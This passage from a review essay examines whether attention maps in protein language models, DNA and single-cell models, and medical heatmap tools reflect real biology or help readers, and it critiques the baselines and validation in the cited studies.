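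The derivation does not justify predicting contacts from attention weights alone. For factored attention, Bhattacharya and colleagues calculated contacts from the whole table $W^{ij}$, which includes the values as well as the weights. For ProtBert-BFD they used only the weights, and that this worked is an empirical finding. A single layer of ordinary attention, with contacts also calculated from its weights, did worse than the Potts model for protein families of every size.

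Attention may avoid one weakness of the older Potts models. Two columns of an alignment can change together because a group of proteins inherited both amino acids from a common ancestor, even if the residues are far apart in the fold. *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (2022) reports that this shared ancestry disturbed contact prediction much less in MSA Transformer, which takes a whole alignment as input, than in Potts models.

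### Selected heads against a perturbation method

Another way to find contacts is to change the input and see how the model's predictions change. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called the Categorical Jacobian. It replaces each residue in turn with each of the 19 other amino acids, reruns the model each time, and records how much the predictions change at every other position. Pairs of positions that strongly affect each other are the predicted contacts. A protein of 200 residues takes 3,801 runs, including one on the original sequence.

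*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compared the Jacobian with a method that takes much less computation and needs only one run. The second method scores every attention head on ten proteins with known structures, then averages the maps of the ten best heads for all other proteins.

To keep the comparison fair, Thorstenson looked for test proteins that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The search started with 553 proteins whose structures became public from September 2022 onwards, after the release of the training data for ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. Only 56 had no close relative in a large sequence database, and 39 of those were long enough. Thorstenson used ten to choose the heads and the other 29 to test them.

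The table gives the share of correct contacts among the $L/2$ highest-ranked pairs, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart.

| Model | Best single head | Average of ten heads | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.396 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.369 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.354 | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| ESM-1b | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.289 |

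The ten heads scored higher than the Jacobian in all four models, and each difference was statistically significant. For ProtT5-XL, the Jacobian measures changes in the model's internal vectors, because the standard version doesn't work on that model. All four comparisons use the same 29 proteins, so their results are not independent. Adding the Jacobian's scores to the attention scores didn't improve on attention alone, so Thorstenson found no sign that the Jacobian provided contact information the heads lacked.

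The method works because it uses known structures to choose the attention heads. When both had 50 labelled proteins, a regression that learned a separate weight for each head did no better than a plain average. The Jacobian needs no labelled proteins, which partly makes up for the computation it requires.

Both methods scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower here than on an older benchmark of 200 proteins. Some of that drop may come from harder test proteins, but some probably comes from the models' prior exposure to the older ones. Earlier figures for contact prediction, including those for attention, may therefore be too high.

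Attention also scored poorly in some models. In two versions of ProGen2, where each residue can attend only to earlier ones in the chain, the average of ten heads scored 0.11 and 0.02 on proteins from the older benchmark. In the smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, attention scored slightly below the Jacobian (0.21 against 0.23). *Sampling at intermediate temperatures is optimal for training large language models* (2026) reports that small transformers can get better at predicting protein sequences while their attention matches the contact map less well. It also notes that nobody knows in advance which layer has the most informative attention.

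Thorstenson's comparison measures how well each method finds contacts in real proteins, not how faithful it is to the model. The Jacobian is a causal test of whether changing one residue affects the model's prediction of another. If there is no effect, the Jacobian is right about the model when it omits the pair, even if the residues touch and the comparison counts the omission as a missed contact. The two methods agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs they selected. Where they differ, attention may predict the protein's contacts better while the Jacobian describes the model better.

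### Why structure does not explain a prediction of function

A model that predicts what a protein does often consists of a pretrained language model with a small classifier on top. If the developers keep the pretrained part fixed, its attention heads produce the same maps for a given protein whether the classifier detects allergens, enzymes or membrane proteins. Those maps can show contacts accurately, but they can't explain why the classifiers label a protein as an enzyme but not as an allergen.

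Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, similarly argue that even if the attention of a protein-generating model captures the relevant interactions between residues, the model may not use this information when it generates a sequence. They describe a common kind of study in which researchers search the attention maps for a known biological property, find it in an attention head, and conclude that the model has learned it. Their review also cites a study that found attention alone inadequate for interpreting predictions of how strongly chemical compounds bind to proteins.

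Nayar, Tartici and Altman (2025), in *Paying attention to attention*, looked for functional residues in 20,085 human proteins with the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads in each layer.
2. Add up the attention that each residue receives from all the others, and divide by the largest total.
3. Sort the residues by this score and fit two straight lines to the resulting curve, one to the steep part and one to the flat part.
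4. Choose the layer where the angle between the lines is closest to 90 degrees, and keep the residues on the steep part.

Most proteins have fewer than ten of these "high-attention sites", and they usually appear around the tenth of 33 layers. Among proteins with a known active site (the part of an enzyme where its reaction takes place), 40.9% of the high-attention sites were within 8 angstroms of it, compared with 3.83% of randomly chosen residues. Within 4 angstroms, the figures were 17.9% and 0.85%. The method never uses the active sites to choose a layer or head, so that choice can't explain the match.

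Random residues are a weak baseline, though. Active sites tend to stay the same across related proteins, so picking the most conserved residues would also find many of them without a transformer. Conservation can't account for all the high-attention sites, since more than half are at positions where no amino acid appears in more than half of the family. But among the high-attention sites where every relative has the same amino acid, 92.7% coincide with a known active site, so conservation could account for much of the overlap. It would help to take equal numbers of high-attention and highly conserved residues from each protein and compare how many of each are near an active site.

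Nayar and colleagues are inconsistent about whether ESM-2 uses the high-attention sites. They write that the model "relies on their identification" to group proteins, but later that they do not claim the sites take part in its "decision-making". The later statement fits the evidence better, because they did not test the effect of changing or hiding any of the sites. In addition, ESM-2 is trained to predict hidden residues, not to sort proteins into families. Thorstenson's results give these sites little support, because Nayar and colleagues found that attention was most similar to the contact map in the last layer for 94.7% of proteins, long after the high-attention sites had appeared.

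*UNKAI* (Ukai, Fujita and Terada, 2026) describes a model that judges whether two enzymes carry out the same reaction. It uses attention closer to the prediction, to pool each protein into a single vector. Ukai and colleagues say the attention weights make the model more interpretable. When used to rank residues, the weights identified active sites with an AUROC of 0.776 and binding sites with 0.740, but did little better than chance for chemically modified residues (0.593) and no better than chance for natural variants (0.486). The weights do help the model, since replacing attention with a plain average lowered the AUROC on the enzyme task from 0.99 to 0.96.

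The meaning of a large weight is less clear in this model. The classifier sees only the difference between the two proteins' pooled vectors. When both enzymes have a heavily weighted catalytic residue, similar residue vectors largely cancel out, which is evidence that the reactions are the same, while different vectors are evidence that the reactions differ. The heatmap would look alike in both cases. Ukai and colleagues found a moderate correlation between attention and conservation but did not test how well conservation alone would find the active sites. They also did not hide the heavily weighted residues to see whether the prediction changed.

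### The allergen test

In *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps from allergen classifiers highlight epitopes, the parts of a protein that the immune system recognises. Safety screening of new foods increasingly relies on these classifiers, and their developers often illustrate them with heatmaps that match known epitopes in a few proteins. Yao and colleagues used 61 held-out allergens with recorded epitopes. The classifiers performed very well, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.97.

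The main comparison did not use attention. The table shows how well each kind of score ranked epitope residues above the others.

| Score for each residue | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.501 |
| ESM-2 classifier, integrated gradients | 0.476 |
| ESM-2 classifier, occlusion | 0.496 |
| DeepPlantAllergy (a published classifier), integrated gradients | 0.524 |
| Separate output trained on known epitopes | 0.634 |

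A supplementary comparison added the weights of the classifiers' attention layers, including the pooling attention on top of ESM-2, and gave the same overall result. Yao and colleagues did not test the attention heads inside ESM-2, so the study isn't evidence about the kind of head that matches contacts. They also used the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, the model in which Thorstenson's method did worse than the Jacobian.

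The integrated gradients were faithful to the classifier, at least to some extent, even though they didn't match the epitopes. Hiding the 40% of residues they ranked highest lowered the predicted chance of an allergen by 0.238 on average, while hiding the same number of random residues raised it by 0.023. Yao and colleagues call agreement with epitopes "immunological faithfulness", but it concerns biology rather than the model. They also tested replacing every residue with each alternative, and the results suggested that the classifier responds to general chemical properties such as charge.

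The last row of the table is evidence that a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. The separate output used the same ESM-2 vectors as the allergen classifier and learned to find epitopes moderately well. Yet training on epitopes improved neither the classifier's accuracy nor the agreement between its explanations and the epitopes. Apparently, the classifier could recognise allergens without this information.

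The epitope records are incomplete, so a residue now counted as a mistake may turn out to be part of an epitope. The benchmark also covers only continuous stretches of the chain, whereas antibodies can recognise a patch of residues that come together when the chain folds. These limitations could hide some agreement with the scores, though the separate output did learn something from the same imperfect records.

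### What a fair test needs

Researchers who choose attention heads by their match with known biology need to test them on other proteins. Suppose that none of a model's 480 heads tracks contacts, and that each would place an average of 2% of its large weights on contacts over many proteins. If scores on a small sample vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best head would score about 5% on that sample, then fall back to about 2% on new proteins. Reporting the scores of all 480 heads would let readers see that the best score was within the range expected by chance.

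The test proteins also shouldn't be close relatives of the training proteins. When Ukai and colleagues kept related proteins from appearing in both sets, their model's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.90. They had measured how well its attention finds active sites on the original test set, which could include relatives of the training proteins.

A baseline should use whatever easily obtained information could produce the same match. For contacts this might be a Potts model, and for active sites it might be the most conserved residues or the amino acids that most often occur there. To show that attention explains a prediction of function, researchers also need to hide the highlighted residues and compare the effect on the prediction with that of hiding other residues.

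Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff (2024), in *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction*, met several of these conditions, although they used integrated gradients instead of attention weights. They scored all 480 heads of a ProtBert model on test proteins, corrected for the number of heads, and looked for heads that both contributed to the prediction and matched the known sites. They also measured relevance at the model's input. When the model predicted that a protein belongs to the cell membrane, the important residues tended to be in the parts that cross the membrane. For the broad labels "catalytic activity" and "binding", they found no match with the annotated sites. When the model had to assign enzymes to one of six classes, the important residues matched active and binding sites in five of them. The membrane result would still benefit from comparison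 with a simpler method, because the parts of a protein that cross a membrane mostly repel water, and a standard hydrophobicity scale would find many of them without a neural network.

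## Genomics and single-cell models: does attention reveal gene regulation?

Attention in single-cell models recovers some known regulatory links, but it adds almost nothing to simple gene statistics for predicting which genes will respond to an experiment. In models that read DNA, attention can indicate pairs of proteins that work together, but results were weak in the most demanding test so far, which used artificial sequences.

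Cells control their genes largely through transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA near a gene and turn its activity up or down. Each factor tends to bind a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. A gene regulatory network is a list of which factors control which genes. An attention matrix is also a table of links between positions or genes, so it can look like a gene regulatory network.

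### How attention came to be read as regulation

In *Transformer Architecture and Attention Mechanisms in Genome Data Analysis*, Choi and Lee (2023) counted the journal papers that applied transformers or attention to genome data. They found four from 2019, nine from 2020, 32 from 2021 and 59 from 2022. The count includes papers that used attention only to improve predictions, but claims about interpretation also spread in those years. *DeepGRN* (2021), which presents a model of where transcription factors bind, says the model's attention modules help to interpret how it recognises important patterns. *Genomics enters the deep learning era* (2022) calls networks with attention "directly interpretable". *Applications of transformer-based language models in bioinformatics* (2023) lists self-attention as an advantage for interpretation, because attention maps from the DNA model DNABERT could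 show the areas that contributed to its decisions.

Some of these interpretations rest on little evidence. *Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding Sites Using a Combined Deep Learning Approach* (2022) shows two heatmaps of attention along DNA. One is brightest in the middle, which the paper takes to mean that the model detects a binding site at the peak of the experimental signal. But researchers often centre such sequences on that peak, so a model that always favoured the middle could produce the same heatmap. The other has two bright spots, which the paper interprets as two binding sites in the sequence. But the heatmaps average the weights over whole datasets, so the two spots could also come from sequences with one site each, in different places.

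### Pairs of factors in DNA

Ullah and Ben-Hur (2021), in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features*, developed a more systematic method, SATORI. It looks for pairs of transcription factors that act together on the same stretch of DNA. The model first learns a prediction task, such as whether a stretch of DNA is accessible to proteins in a given type of cell. SATORI then extracts the pairs in five steps:

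1. A convolutional layer scans the DNA with a set of filters, each of which responds to a short pattern. The model keeps the strongest response in each window of about six letters, so a sequence of 600 letters becomes about 100 positions.
2. A self-attention layer computes a weight for every pair of positions. SATORI combines the heads by taking the largest weight for each pair.
3. SATORI assigns each weight to the filters that were active at the two positions, and collects the weights for each pair of filters over all test sequences. It drops pairs whose largest weight is below a cut-off, usually 0.10.
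4. A statistical test compares the remaining weights with those from background sequences.
5. A matching program compares each filter with a database of known motifs, which turns a pair of filters into a pair of named factors.

In human promoters (the stretches of DNA where gene activity starts), SATORI reported 123 pairs. Four were in TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links, and nine were in HIPPIE, a database of proteins that bind to each other. Both overlaps were statistically significant, but most of the pairs were in neither database, perhaps partly because the databases are incomplete.

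Ullah and Ben-Hur also compared SATORI with a causal method from *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018). That method alters one motif and measures how much the importance of another motif changes. SATORI found 14 of the causal method's 15 top pairs in human promoters, and ran 8 to 20 times faster across the datasets. This suggests that attention misses few of the interactions the model depends on most, but it doesn't show how many of SATORI's other pairs the causal method would confirm.

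### A test with planted pairs

*A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) tested SATORI on artificial sequences because nobody has a complete list of the motif pairs that cooperate in real DNA. Each positive sequence contained three interacting pairs of motifs, with the two motifs of a pair 8 to 15 letters apart. Negative sequences had one to three single motifs, at least 40 letters apart.

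One set of sequences had 60 planted interacting pairs among 25 factors. The basic model recovered these pairs with an F1 of 0.33, and a version with a recurrent layer before the attention scored 0.36. Listing all 300 possible pairs would also give an F1 of 0.33, with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 1.

The comparison is a little harsh, because SATORI had to discover the motifs from raw DNA and then name them, which introduces errors. When Jabeen and Ben-Hur loaded known motifs into the filters in a separate experiment, recovery of the pairs improved. A model could also do well on the task by counting motifs, without learning which ones belong together, because positive sequences contained six planted motifs and negative ones at most three. A low score could therefore mean that the model never learned the pairs, or that it learned them but its attention didn't reveal them.

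The recurrent layer, which should make attention harder to interpret, didn't lower the F1 here and raised the model's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96. A model with extra layers after the attention classified sequences better than the basic model but recovered the pairs slightly less well.

Jabeen and Ben-Hur recommend adding a penalty during training for attention that spreads over many positions. The penalty is based on the entropy of the weights,

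$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

which is 1.39 for four equal weights and 0.17 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The penalty made the reported pairs more precise on artificial data. On human promoters it increased the number of pairs found, but the model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.79. Without a list of true pairs, a larger number is not in itself an improvement.

### Extracting a network from single cells

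Single-cell models take as input the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. The two best known are scGPT, trained on 33 million human cells, and Geneformer, trained on about 30 million. Each gene is one position in the input, like a word in a sentence. scGPT also encodes how active each gene is, while Geneformer lists the genes in order of activity. Both learn by predicting hidden parts of the input. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) still listed gene network inference among the standard uses of both models.

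To extract a network, a researcher runs a set of cells through the model and saves the attention matrices. The researcher then averages them over heads and then over cells to get one score for each ordered pair of genes. The researcher may keep only the pairs that include a transcription factor, and takes the highest-scoring pairs as the network.

The choice of attention heads affects the result, as Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) found in *scPRINT* when they compared their own single-cell model with others. For scPRINT, they tried both averaging all the heads and selecting heads that matched part of a reference network. For scGPT, they averaged the heads of the last layer.

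Kalfon and colleagues also had to decide which gene in a pair is the regulator, because attention doesn't show this. The weights in each row sum to 1, so if the rows are regulators, the weights for a transcription factor with 500 targets can average at most 0.002, while those for a factor with two targets can average 0.5. The researchers swapped rows and columns when they compared the networks with Omnipath, a collection of links mostly from the literature, but not when they used another reference, in which a few factors had very many targets. This may be sensible for scoring, but the reference, not the model, determined which gene counted as the regulator.

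On the Omnipath reference, scPRINT and scGPT recovered 67% and 42% more links, respectively, than GENIE3, an older method that predicts each gene's activity from the others by regression. On a second reference, made up of links supported by two kinds of experiment in embryonic stem cells, scPRINT did best, while scGPT and Geneformer sometimes did worse than random guessing. On a third, from experiments that switched off genes one at a time, GENIE3 beat the average of scPRINT's attention heads. scPRINT overtook it only when Kalfon and colleagues selected heads using part of that reference.

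Attention heads that matched one reference were generally of little use for matching another. The evidence is stronger for protein models, where heads chosen on ten proteins also found contacts in new ones. Different experiments measure different kinds of links between genes, so the gene network found in a model's attention depends partly on the reference used.

### Does attention recover known links?

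*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the most extensive test of attention in these models, with 37 analyses. It separates two questions that earlier work often merged: whether attention recovers known regulatory links, and whether it predicts which genes change when an experiment silences or activates another gene.

Attention recovers known regulatory links to some extent. In the main version of Geneformer, which has 18 layers of 18 heads, attention in the late layers matched TRRUST best, with an AUROC of up to 0.75. Early layers better matched a database of protein-protein interactions. Kendiukhov calls this comparison of layers exploratory. In a check on nine transcription factors with enough known targets, late-layer attention tended to rank the targets above other genes for all nine, with an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.67 depending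 on the layer.

A score can reach a high AUROC against TRRUST without identifying specific regulatory links. Some transcription factors have many recorded targets, and some genes have many recorded regulators, so a score that only picks out well-connected genes will do well. Kendiukhov tested this with scrambled networks in which each gene keeps its number of links. These gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the real network, so about three quarters of the advantage over chance came from the number of links.

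Two other checks seem to contradict each other. When Kendiukhov removed the part of the attention score that co-expression (how closely two genes' activities rise and fall together) could explain, 97% of the late-layer signal remained. Removing the part that the genes' expression statistics could explain, in a leukaemia cell line called K562, eliminated about three quarters of the signal and lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. Simple correlation between genes lost only about 9% of its signal in that check. The likely explanation is that attention depends heavily on how active and variable each gene is, and doesn't just copy co-expression.

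Performance also varied between cell types. In RPE1, a retinal cell line, attention had an average AUROC of only 0.56 across 54 factors, with large differences between factors. These results are evidence that attention contains some regulatory information, but not that it provides a network biologists could use without further checks.

Kendiukhov proposes improving the network by sorting cells into groups of similar state before scoring the gene pairs. With five to seven groups, this raised the recovery of TRRUST links among the top-ranked pairs in brain tissue by up to 1.85 times. The steps listed in the paper calculate the scores within each group from correlations in gene activity. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about attention, although the paper presents the method as a way to get more from it.

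### Does attention predict which genes change?

For the other question, Kendiukhov used experiments that silenced genes one at a time in K562 cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, he ranked the other genes by attention in unaltered cells and checked the ranking against which genes changed in the experiment. He compared attention with correlation between genes and with three statistics that need no model: a gene's average activity, its variance, and its dropout rate (how often the measurement records no activity). The table also gives results for RPE1 cells, with more than a thousand silenced genes.

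| Ranking | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Each gene statistic alone | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| The three statistics together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change from adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

Attention was clearly better than chance, but each of the simple statistics did better, and adding attention to them made almost no difference. Kendiukhov repeated the K562 comparison with a more flexible prediction method, other measures of accuracy, and target genes that the predictor had not seen in training. The largest gain from adding attention was 0.009 in the area under the precision-recall curve, a relative improvement of less than 4%.

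Attention did better than correlation in RPE1 but worse when experimenters activated genes in K562 instead of silencing them (0.55 against 0.65). Kendiukhov attributes the advantage in RPE1 to attention being a better stand-in for the simple statistics, and tested this by comparing each changed gene with five unchanged ones that had similar statistics. The AUROC fell to 0.57 for attention and 0.56 for correlation, so most of the advantage disappeared. A comparison with correlation alone would have made attention look successful in RPE1.

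### Why the two answers differ

Ranking genes by variance gives the same list for all 280 experiments, whichever gene is silenced, so the list contains no information about what any particular gene regulates. The ranking does well because active, variable genes are more likely to show a detectable change in almost any experiment.

A ranking can be right about regulation and still be worse at predicting change. In an invented example with four genes, one transcription factor directly controls genes A and B. When an experimenter silences the factor, A changes, but B stays the same because another factor compensates. Gene C isn't a direct target but changes because A affects it.

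| Gene | Direct target | Changes | Rank by attention | Rank by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | 2 |
| B | yes | no | 2 | 3 |
| C | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
| D | no | no | 4 | 4 |

Attention identifies the direct targets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, while variance does no better than chance (0.5). For predicting which genes change, variance has an AUROC of 1 and attention has 0.75. Adding attention to variance therefore can't improve that prediction, even though only attention carries information about regulation.

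Kendiukhov therefore concludes only that attention adds nothing useful to this prediction, which leaves open whether it contains regulatory information. The simple statistics are the better choice for predicting the effect of silencing a gene. Finding direct targets requires a different test, and the experiments could provide a fairer one. One could pick a gene and ask which of the 280 silenced genes affect it, instead of asking which genes change when a given gene is silenced. That gene's variance would then be the same in every comparison, so it couldn't help the prediction.

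### Could the test have detected a signal?

Kendiukhov simulated cells with a known network of 300 genes, including 20 transcription factors with six to eight direct targets each. Adding scores for pairs of genes to the simple statistics raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. When Kendiukhov shuffled the labels that marked the true targets, the AUROC changed by between −0.04 and +0.06.

This shows that the test can detect links between genes. But Kendiukhov had scaled the simulated genes to have equal variance, which removed the main competing predictor. In the real data, the simple statistics already reach 0.895, leaving much less room for a small regulatory signal to improve the score. Kendiukhov calculates that an improvement of 0.005 would be detectable in the K562 data, and acknowledges that attention may still contain information about a few direct targets that is too sparse to affect the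 overall score.

### Silencing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also tested whether the heads that best match TRRUST matter for the perturbation result, by setting their outputs to zero so that they contributed nothing to later layers. With all 324 of Geneformer's heads active, the AUROC was 0.704. Removing the five, ten, 20 or 50 heads that best matched TRRUST caused no significant drop (the AUROC stayed between 0.701 and 0.704), while removing 20 random heads significantly lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones and that the relevant information is spread across the network.

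Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. Kendiukhov reports the score of 0.704 for attention in layer 13. If the scores after silencing also came from layer 13, changing a later layer could not have affected them, because the model computes layer 13 first. This would explain why silencing all the heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward network in layer 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. The heads that match TRRUST tend to be in late layers, while random heads come from all layers, so silencing random heads would lower the score more whether or not they had anything to do with regulation. Kendiukhov did check that the interventions changed the model's internal vectors and output, but a change in the output doesn't show that layer 13 changed. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would settle this.

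A similar experiment on scGPT measured recovery of TRRUST links. Silencing the 20 best-matching of its 96 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain, compared with averages of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 for 20 random heads. The differences were within the variation between random choices, so this is better evidence that no small group of heads holds the regulatory information. Neither experiment measured whether silencing heads made the models worse at their own task of predicting gene activity, so neither shows which heads those predictions depend on.

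The vectors that pass between layers might reveal gene regulation better than attention does. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that the similarity between two genes' vectors helped to identify TRRUST links. Adding this similarity to basic expression statistics raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.627 in kidney cells, but by only 0.028 in lung. The gains fell to at most 0.003 when the test links shared no factor or target gene with the training links. The vectors therefore help to rank links between genes that the predictor has already seen, but are of little use for entirely new genes.

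### How genomics papers check their explanations

Tests this extensive are rare in genomics. The survey by Zhou and colleagues showed that most papers in the field use a single interpretability method and very few check an explanation in the laboratory.

The survey's percentages cover all interpretability methods, from SHAP to attention, and Zhou and colleagues don't give separate figures for attention. One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the language model's answers, so extraction errors are probably a minor problem. The selection of papers is a bigger problem, because they came from a keyword search of abstracts with no reported screening afterwards. A paper could qualify by mentioning an "attention mechanism", "protein" and "deep learning", even if it offered no explanations. The survey is good evidence that weak validation is common, but its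 exact percentages may not apply to papers that present attention heatmaps.

Zhou and colleagues also compared five explanation methods on three DNA models that predict where five transcription factors bind. The methods included integrated gradients, LIME and the systematic mutation of each DNA letter, but not raw attention. Their results often differed. The average rank correlation between two methods never exceeded 0.373, and even the most similar pair shared only about 13 of their 20 most important positions.

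For CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif, the methods usually highlighted at least half of the known binding site. For SP1 and TBP, they almost always missed it. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could predict binding from the overall mix of letters. If it did, no short stretch of DNA would explain the prediction, and a map that misses the motif might still be faithful to the model. Removing the highlighted letters hardly changed the predictions for these two factors, which fits this possibility.

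Zhou and colleagues suggest that a study compare at least three kinds of method, including attention, although their own benchmark left attention out. They also recommend choosing candidates for laboratory tests at random from the whole range of scores and publishing the list in advance. For a gene network, this would mean testing some pairs with low attention as well as those with the highest. The results would show how often high-attention pairs missing from TRRUST are real links, and whether they are real more often than other pairs.

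## Do heatmaps help the people who read them?

Clinicians often say they like heatmaps, but the maps have rarely improved diagnoses in studies that separated the map's effect from that of the model's prediction. Very few of those studies used heatmaps made from attention weights. This lack of evidence matters most to people who defend attention maps as useful for showing readers where to look, even if the maps don't faithfully reflect how the model reached its prediction, because that defense depends on the maps helping readers.

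Readers may like a heatmap, find the relevant evidence faster with it, or make better decisions with it. Papers often don't distinguish these benefits, although a doctor can like a map that doesn't affect their decisions, or be led quickly to the wrong place.

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, reviewed 68 papers on transparent models for medical images and found that only three had evaluated them with the intended users. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, later found 51 studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians judged or used explanations. Twenty of these studies used Grad-CAM, only two used attention maps, and about two thirds had ten clinicians or fewer.

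Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust, 24 reported that explanations increased it, and 23 of 34 studies reported that explanations improved decisions. But the review counts one study as a success even though most of the improvement came from the model's prediction. The 35 neurosurgeons in that study went from 82.5% to 88.5% correct, and adding the heatmap accounted for less than one percentage point of the gain, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect.

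### Attention highlights in medical abstracts

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested plain attention weights on medical text. Five medical experts each sorted 200 abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The interface showed the type predicted by XLNet, a transformer, and the predicted probability. Three versions marked words by their attention weights in the last layer, averaged over heads, using a shaded background, darker text or a bar under each word. A fourth left the text unmarked.

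The experts rated how helpful they found the highlighted words and the predicted probability on a scale from 1 to 5. The probability received an average rating above 4 for every type of article. The reported averages for the highlights were much lower, from 1.57 (bars, on broad summaries of evidence) to 2.58 (shaded background, on systematic reviews). Bars were the least popular style, although people generally judge lengths more precisely than shades.

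The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, in which higher numbers mean a heavier load.

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Shaded background | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Darker text | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

The experts found the task easier with shading than with plain text, and harder with the other two styles. These differences are only suggestive, because there were only five experts and the standard deviations were 16 to 31 points.

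Carvallo and colleagues did not report whether the highlights changed the experts' accuracy, confidence or speed. The experts rated their own performance as best with plain text. The study is therefore evidence about how much the experts liked the highlights and how much effort they felt they spent, and the result for liking was poor. The task may also have left little room for highlights to help, because XLNet's average F1 was 0.97, so the experts could usually rely on its label, and an abstract is short enough to read without a guide.

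### Finding the evidence faster

The defence of heatmaps as pointers depends on their saving time, which few studies measure well. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without a heatmap and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Reading time fell by about 25%, and accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But people tend to read a scan faster the second time anyway. A fairer design would have included heatmaps for half of the scans on the first reading.

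Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found no saving in a more controlled experiment. They asked 92 radiologists to grade 15 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. No model was involved. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand to mark the areas most likely to look diseased, so they could not reflect how a model worked, but they should have been reasonably good guides to where to look.

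The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, often before looking at the suggestion. But the groups with and without heatmaps did not differ significantly in time or errors. Only one of the seven groups had no heatmap, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

A heatmap that leads readers to a spot quickly helps only if they can tell what is there. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* reports that radiologists who looked at highlighted areas on lung-screening scans agreed on the main label for just 12% of them. Those maps were made by occlusion, but attention maps also mark a location without showing what to look for.

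### Making better decisions

Researchers have to show a heatmap separately from the model's prediction to measure what it adds to a decision. *A Weakly Supervised Deep Learning Model and Human–Machine Fusion* had two pathologists grade 445 slides of kidney cancer unaided, then again with both the model's diagnoses and heatmaps of its attention weights, so any change in their grading could have come from either.

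Wollek and colleagues avoided this problem in a reader study of their pneumothorax maps, which combine attention with gradients. Three radiologists judged 160 X-rays, first with the model's prediction and then with a map as well. Two other studies added the map before the prediction. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists whether each of 200 breast lesions was malignant. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 40 radiographers and 54 students to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of the arm and hand.

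The table compares these studies with the one on neurosurgeons. The figures are the share of correct answers, except in the first row, where they are the share of pneumothoraces detected.

| Study | Kind of map | Before the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wollek and colleagues | Attention with gradients | 61% | 64% |
| Jungmann and colleagues | Occlusion | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 52.2% | 52.8% |
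| Neurosurgeons, described by Ud Din and colleagues | SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The largest gain came with the attention-based maps, but it was only three more correct readings out of 135. Grad-CAM maps brought no improvement in the same study. Only the first row bears directly on attention, and even there the gradients may account for much of the result.

The model's prediction helped readers more than the heatmap did. When Jungmann and colleagues added the model's answer and its certainty, readers' accuracy rose to 77.8%. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, adding the answer raised accuracy to 60.6%. The experts in Carvallo's study also rated the probability far above the highlights.

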